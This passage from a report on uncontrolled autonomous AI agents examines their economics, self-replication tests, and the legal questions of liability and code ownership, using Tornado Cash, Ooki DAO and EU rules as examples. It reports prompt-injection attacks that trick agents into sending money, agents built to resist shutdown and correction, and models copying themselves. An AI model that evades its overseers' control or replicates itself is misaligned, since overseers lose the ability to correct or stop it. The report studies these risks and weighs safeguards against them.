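In an earlier version, from March, Qu and colleagues read the evidence more favourably. They said that agents could cover their operating costs on a range of tasks, but also warned of a large gap between benchmarks and real work. That version gave more weight to outside obstacles, such as the many websites that ban automated accounts or check that a user is human, and attackers who can hide instructions in the text an agent reads to make it send them money.

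The April version adds that mistakes accumulate over long jobs because an agent builds on its own earlier output. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error, it has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of completing 200 steps without a mistake. An agent that rewrites its own instructions to adapt to a changing market can also break things that used to work.

Agents are improving quickly at longer tasks. Allen and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. An agent that has to pay its rent every month needs to be much more reliable than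 that, though it can survive some failures if it has savings.

Qu and colleagues would deliberately keep some of these obstacles. They suggest that providers watch for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power, that fully automated users face extra costs, and that sensitive services check for a human. Such checks can inconvenience the operators of honest agents, but they may be one of the few ways to stop an agent that has no operator.

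### Why people build agents that no one controls

Many developers build these agents to make money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that trade, sell analysis or launch tokens, and spend part of their income to keep running. Hu and colleagues interviewed experts, founders and developers and found that the people building these agents also have political and social aims. They want decentralisation, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership.

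They also see the lack of a human controller as a reason to trust the agent. Suppose an agent manages a fund for a thousand strangers. If its operator can stop it and withdraw the money, as the owner of a TON wallet can, the investors have to trust the operator. If the key is in a TEE, the investors don't have to worry about the operator stealing the money.

Hu and colleagues point out that protecting an agent from interference also prevents anyone from correcting it when its language model makes things up, responds strongly to a small change in wording or is tricked. They recommend flexible fail-safes. In the example of the fund, the operator could have a key that pauses the agent but can't withdraw anything, so the investors would risk a delay instead of a theft.

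People can also trust an agent because they wrongly believe it is independent. Andy Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts before they appeared, but Hu and colleagues present it as the first agent of this kind and say that supporters trust such agents because no human operator can manipulate them.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

An agent that could copy itself to new machines would be much harder to stop, because shutting down one server would leave the other copies running. But if the copies all rent the same company's model, that company can stop them all by finding and closing their accounts. Each copy also costs money to run. At a dollar an hour each, ten copies cost $240 a day.

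AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models separately on abilities they would need to copy themselves, rather than on the whole process. A model that lacks a necessary ability probably can't copy itself, but AISI cautions that passing every test would not prove that a model could. In results from the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

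Allen and colleagues report that models have already created running copies of themselves on the same machine. They say that copying to outside infrastructure "remains out of reach" because models succeed at many of the parts but not at the whole task, and have particular trouble with identity checks. Their survey dates from August 2026, but the AISI results are about a year old, and newer models may do better.

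An agent doesn't need to be able to copy itself if a person sets up the copies for it. Somebody who wants an agent to be hard to stop can pass the identity checks, rent servers from several companies and then leave the agent to run. The companies would at least have a record of who opened the accounts.

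## Who answers for the code and who owns it

Giving up the power to change a contract does not settle who owns its code or who is liable for what it does. Suppose an agent copies the Uniswap exchange, launches the copy and gives up the admin key, so that nobody can change the new contract. Uniswap's programmers may still own the copyright in most of the code, and a regulator may still pursue the person who set up the agent for running an unlicensed exchange.

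### How American rules look for an operator

Most American financial rules apply to whoever runs a service, not to the software. In 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, issued guidance on how its rules cover cryptocurrency. As Allen and colleagues describe it, people who hold or spend their own coins are "users", while "exchangers" and "administrators" count as money transmitters. *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019) quotes FinCEN's director at the time, Jennifer Shasky Calvery, who said that intermediaries moving virtual currency from one person to another must register unless an exception applies. They must also have an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and file reports.

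Under this test, an agent that buys weather data with its operator's money is only a user's tool. If the agent accepts other people's ether and passes it on for a fee, someone is probably operating as a money transmitter.

Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, supplying software that makes payments anonymous is not money transmission, but using it to run an anonymising service is. Similarly, developers do not become money transmitters by writing a decentralised application, but they do if they deploy it to transmit money. For wallets, the classification depends mainly on who controls the funds, so a company is a money transmitter if it holds its customers' keys, but not if it only supplies software for them to hold their own.

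Responsibility is easy to assign when a service's operator holds the money. Bitcoin Fog, a mixer (a service that hides where coins came from), took customers' bitcoin into its own wallets before paying out other coins. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. These rules are harder to apply when the contract itself holds the money.

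### Ooki DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs a project by voting with tokens. In 2021 the company bZeroX handed control of its trading contracts to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, and one founder said this would make the project "future-proof" against regulation.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, disagreed. In September 2022 it settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for offering leveraged trading without registration. It argued that everyone who had voted with their tokens belonged to an unincorporated association, which can be sued like a club. Since the DAO had no office, the CFTC delivered the court papers through the website's chat box and an online forum. Nobody came forward to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the law, fined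 it $643,542 and ordered its website offline.

A default judgment is weak authority because the judge hears no defense. But in a 2024 case about Lido, a service for earning rewards on ether, another federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that Lido's DAO was a general partnership whose large investors could be personally liable. An agent that hands its contract to token voters may therefore spread the liability without ending it.

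### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, works without anyone holding the customers' money. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ETH, in a pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same sum to a new address by supplying a mathematical proof that they know the secret code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In May 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools.

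The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use the listed addresses. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the authorities said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, much of it for North Korea's Lazarus hackers.

Six users sued with funding from Coinbase and won in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in November 2024. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody, including the developers, could stop anyone from using the immutable pools, so nobody owned them.

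The Treasury also argued that the pools were "contracts" or "services", which its regulations list as property. The judges answered that a legal contract needs at least two parties who agree, whereas these programs ran for anyone who called them. They also thought a service requires somebody's effort, and saw the pools as tools. They accepted that criminals would benefit, but said updating the law was Congress's job.

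The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling applies to one sanctions law, and only to contracts that nobody can change. It did not protect the people who built and promoted the mixer.

### The prosecutions of Storm and Pertsev

American police arrested Roman Storm, one of the three founders of Tornado Cash, in August 2023. Two years later a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, which carry up to 20 years each.

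Allen and colleagues describe FinCEN's 2019 guidance as the legal basis for the case against Storm. Before the trial, however, prosecutors dropped the claim that he should have registered with FinCEN and argued instead that he had helped transmit money he knew came from crime. The conviction therefore depends more on what Storm knew and did than on whether he registered.

Storm's lawyers asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the verdict. They cited a unanimous Supreme Court ruling of March 2026, which held that an internet provider isn't liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows about the infringement. The provider must also intend it, as when it encourages infringement or tailors its service to it. Prosecutors replied that Storm had deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash while collecting millions in fees.

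At the hearing on 9 April 2026, Failla asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime. He said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that this could be a crime. She told him he had been "better off before you started talking". She also warned both sides not to read too much into her questions.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reports that Failla has since moved the retrial on the two open charges from October 2026 to 26 April 2027 and has not yet ruled on the request for acquittal. Matthew Galeotti, a Department of Justice official, said after the verdict that the department would not approve new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that only automates payments between users, but its New York office is still pursuing this case.

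In May 2024 a Dutch court went further and sentenced another founder, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024) gives the sum laundered as over $2 billion, while Blockworks cites an indictment for $1.2 billion. The judges found that Pertsev had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that people were depositing the proceeds of crime, according to the translated ruling quoted by Blockworks. Under this reasoning, he could be guilty without wanting the laundering or knowing about each deposit.

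Pertsev has appealed, and a Dutch court let him leave prison in the meantime, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, called the Fifth Circuit's ruling "relevant" in DL News's *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling*. She was still discussing the appeal at Dutch Blockchain Week 2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) from the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns on behalf of DeFi developers.

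Neither founder could change the pools. Allen and colleagues think the prosecutions are based on work that kept the service running, such as maintenance, and not on writing the code.

### Who operates a service that an agent runs

An agent can fund, deploy and run a service on somebody's behalf. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is in that case. They leave the question open, but there are several candidates.

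The person who launched the agent is the obvious candidate for responsibility. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* treats a human or an institution as the legal principal even when software does the work. Wu likewise thinks existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent. This view is fairly convincing for licensing rules, since the operator started the business and receives its income.

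Fraud is different because it usually requires intent. In Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme, the operator only told the agent to increase its holdings, so an American prosecutor would struggle to prove intent to defraud. If victims complained and the operator left the agent running, the Dutch court's reasoning would fit quite well, because the operator would have knowingly accepted the risk. Investors might also sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof of intent.

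*The model's developer* supplied the model that wrote the contract but did not choose to launch the contract and receives none of the deposits. If courts applied the Supreme Court's reasoning about internet providers, the developer would not be liable merely for knowing that some customers misuse a general-purpose model. A company that sold a model for launching pyramid schemes would be much more likely to be liable.

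*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) places responsibility on the wallet provider, at least under money-laundering rules. It argues that whoever runs the infrastructure is the regulated business and must identify the customers behind all the agents on its platform. This works for a hosted wallet, where the company holds the keys. It is much less plausible for a company that only publishes wallet software, and an agent that generates its own key has no provider. A duty to identify customers also doesn't make the wallet company liable for the losses of the scheme's investors.

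Users are mostly customers or victims, so they usually don't answer for the code. The Ooki DAO case suggests an exception for people who vote on how the service runs, though a token holder who voted once on a fee has little in common with a founder.

In some cases, nobody may answer for an agent's code. This can happen in two ways, which call for different remedies. If an unknown person launched the agent, that person is legally to blame, but the victims can't find them. Marino and Juels warn that victims may then have no clear way to recover their money. If the person is known but gave up all control years ago, the police can find them but may struggle to prove that they are responsible for the agent's recent actions. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear to whom the current rules would apply if no human directs an agent's transactions.

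A court would probably begin with whoever launched the agent and ask what they knew, what they earned and whether they could have stopped it. This gives an operator who wants to avoid liability a reason to give up control early, including the off switch that would protect users. The law could discourage this by treating the launch of an agent without an off switch as careless in itself.

### American law after the Clarity Act's defeat

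Software developers had hoped Congress would settle some of this. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which passed the House of Representatives in July 2025, would have split cryptocurrency supervision between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The House's version also provided that developers who don't control their users' money are not money transmitters.

The CLARITY Act failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to move forward, with 50 against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. The main dispute was over whether it would stop President Trump and his family from profiting from their crypto businesses, not over developers. Senator Thom Tillis, who voted no, filed a motion that allows the Senate to take the bill up again, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed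 crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). It was still pending on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* (2026) calls it "effectively dead" for the near term and expects the SEC and CFTC to write new rules instead.

Developers are left with FinCEN's guidance and Galeotti's statement, and a later administration could withdraw both. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law, exempts people who develop blockchain protocols or self-custody software, but only from its own requirements.

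Even the Clarity Act's protection might not have helped an agent's operator much, because it was meant for programmers who publish code and have no control over other people's money. An agent that holds the admin key to a pool has that control, and in most cases so does the person who can instruct the agent.

### Services without a provider in the European Union

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires firms that offer crypto services to get a licence. Only a company or similar organisation with an office in the EU can hold one, so an agent can't apply in its own name. According to the regulation's preamble, MiCA doesn't cover services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary", but it does cover services that are only partly decentralised. It does not define "fully decentralised".

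The agent's exchange would have a good case for being exempt if it were an immutable pool that paid its deployer no fees and had no official website. If the agent can change the fee, or its operator runs a website and takes a share of each trade, a regulator could argue that there is an intermediary. Deployers therefore again have an incentive to give up control.

The EU's AI Act also places duties on "providers" and "deployers", both of which must be people or organisations. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under their own authority, but someone who uses an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. The Act has no special rule for an agent with no person or organisation behind it. Wu describes agents from anonymous developers on decentralised infrastructure as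 an unresolved case.

A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so injured people can claim compensation without proving negligence. If no liable company can be identified, countries may pay victims from a public compensation scheme. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so it probably wouldn't help people who lost deposits in a faulty smart contract.

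### Whether an agent's agreements bind anyone

In the United States, a person can be bound by an agreement their software made. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew of the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person to be bound. The agreement between ClawBank's two agents is therefore easier to enforce than it may sound, provided the companies behind them authorised the deal.

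Deals that no sensible person would have made are harder to judge. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led the firm B2C2's trading software to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The argument for the buyers was that the price was an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020 that programs have no knowledge, so it examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. He had not been trying to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won.

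That test suits a program with fixed rules but is much less useful for a language model, because the operator who wrote "buy or sell something" had no particular price in mind. A court might look instead at the limits the operator set and whether the other side should have noticed the error. If the operator gave the agent a cap of $100 and told the other side so, a purchase for $5,000 would be hard to enforce.

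A smart contract usually pays before anyone can raise such objections. The dispute is then about whether somebody has to return the money, and the recipient may be known only by a blockchain address.

### Who owns code that an agent writes

The Fifth Circuit held that nobody owns an immutable contract, but somebody can still own the copyright in its code. The copyright owner can stop people from copying the code into a new contract, but can't stop them from calling the existing one on Ethereum.

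American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refused when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, noting that the law ties the length of copyright to the author's lifetime and refers to authors' heirs and signatures, which make little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

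Thaler had named the machine as the sole author, and the judges did not decide how much a person has to contribute. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, because the same prompt can produce many different outputs. A person can still own the parts they wrote themselves, their creative changes to the output, and their selection and arrangement of the material.

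If an operator types "make an exchange like Uniswap with a lower fee" and publishes whatever the agent produces, the new code probably has no owner in the United States. Model companies' terms often give the customer any rights in the output, but a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. The operator can't rely on secrecy instead, because the bytecode is public.

Under British law, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and the copyright lasts 50 years. For code written by an agent, that would probably be the operator, though a model developer could also claim to have made the arrangements. The rule dates from 1988, courts have hardly used it, and the government has consulted on abolishing it. It is also doubtful whether such code would meet the ordinary requirement of originality.

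### A modified copy of Uniswap's third version

Uniswap's second version was released under an open-source licence, so SushiSwap could copy it. For the third version, released in May 2021, Uniswap Labs chose the Business Source License. Anyone could read, change and test the code, but commercial use required permission, which Uniswap's token holders could grant by vote. On 1 April 2023 this restriction ended and the code came under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The exchange PancakeSwap launched its own version of the code within days.

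An agent that deployed a copy of Uniswap's third version for real trading in March 2023 without permission would have infringed the copyright. A month later, the same deployment would have been legal if the agent followed the GPL. The blockchain would have accepted it either time, so an agent has to check the licence and its dates before copying code. Uniswap's fourth version has a similar licence, which is due to become open-source by June 2027.

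Suppose the agent copies 950 lines of the third version today and writes 50 new ones, and the operator then adds 20 lines by hand. The copy has several legal statuses at once:

| Part of the copy | Owner in the United States | Owner in Britain | What another developer needs to reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 copied lines | Uniswap's authors or Uniswap Labs | the same | to follow the GPL |
| 50 lines by the agent | probably nobody | possibly the operator | nothing in the United States; possibly permission in Britain |
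| 20 lines by the operator | the operator, if they are original enough | the operator, on the same condition | to follow the operator's licence |

If an agent adds 50 lines to 950 lines of Uniswap's GPL-licensed code, the GPL covers the whole modified program, so the agent's operator has to publish the 50 lines with the rest. But in the United States, the operator has no copyright in those lines and so can't hold others to the GPL for them. A competitor could copy only those lines into a closed product, but one who copies the whole file still has to follow the GPL because of Uniswap's code.

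Some edits wouldn't be protected by copyright even if a person made them. Changing the fee from 0.30% to 0.05% replaces a few numbers, and copyright protects how code is written, not the formula it carries out. The agent also wouldn't need a licence to write a new exchange with the same formula, as long as it doesn't reproduce Uniswap's code from its training data.

It isn't settled whether deploying bytecode counts as "distributing" it under the GPL, but there is a good argument that it does, because thousands of nodes receive a copy.

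### Enforcing a licence against an unknown deployer

American courts treat open-source licence terms as enforceable, but this helps a copyright owner only if they can find the infringer. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that violating the conditions of such a licence can be copyright infringement, not just breach of contract.

If someone copies an exchange, the original's owner could start with the companies that serve the copy. American law lets copyright owners send a takedown notice to whoever hosts the website or source code, and ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the host to identify its customer. The owner can also sue an unnamed "John Doe" and demand records from an exchange that cashed out the copy's fees. In 2022, a New York court allowed lawyers to notify an unknown thief by sending a token with a link to the court papers to the thief's wallet.

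None of this removes the copy from the chain. If the deployer is an agent that has no website and collects its fees in ether, the owner may win the case and get nothing. For Uniswap, the threat of a lawsuit was probably always more useful against established companies, which have users and a reputation to lose.

### Proposals for filling the gaps

One proposal is to register each agent under a named person, so that victims would have somebody to sue. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* uses the phrase "Know Your Agent", after the rule that banks must know their customers. The main objection is that fraudsters wouldn't register, and Ethereum couldn't force them to. Registration could still work at exchanges and wallet companies, which can turn away unregistered agents.

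Lawmakers could also make whoever launches an agent strictly liable for the harm it does, whether or not they were careless. This would remove the argument over what the operator knew. But it would burden honest developers most, because they are the ones victims can find, and it might encourage others to launch their agents anonymously.

Compulsory insurance or a deposit would set aside money to repay losses, but the right amount is hard to choose. If an agent's contract takes a total of $100,000 from 500 people, a deposit of $10,000 returns a tenth of their losses. A deposit of $100,000 would repay everyone in full but would keep out most small developers.

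Allen and colleagues mention programmable arbitration, in which the contract includes a way to settle disputes. For example, it could hold back a payment for a week and let an arbitrator return the money. Nobody then has to search for a defendant, but this works only if the deployer chose to include arbitration in the contract.

The most ambitious proposal is to make the agent a legal person, as a company is. The agent could then own its wallet and code, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider such a status for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year because they were concerned that manufacturers could escape responsibility. An operator could do the same by launching an agent with $50 in its wallet, collecting the profits elsewhere and leaving the victims to sue the agent.

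Ordinary company law already comes close to allowing a program to run a company that has no owners. ClawBank says its agent Manfred formed an American company, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then resign as its last member. But some states dissolve a company that has no members, and a court might not accept the arrangement. Courts can hold owners liable when they use a company as a front for fraud, but it may be hard to identify an owner if the last member has resigned.
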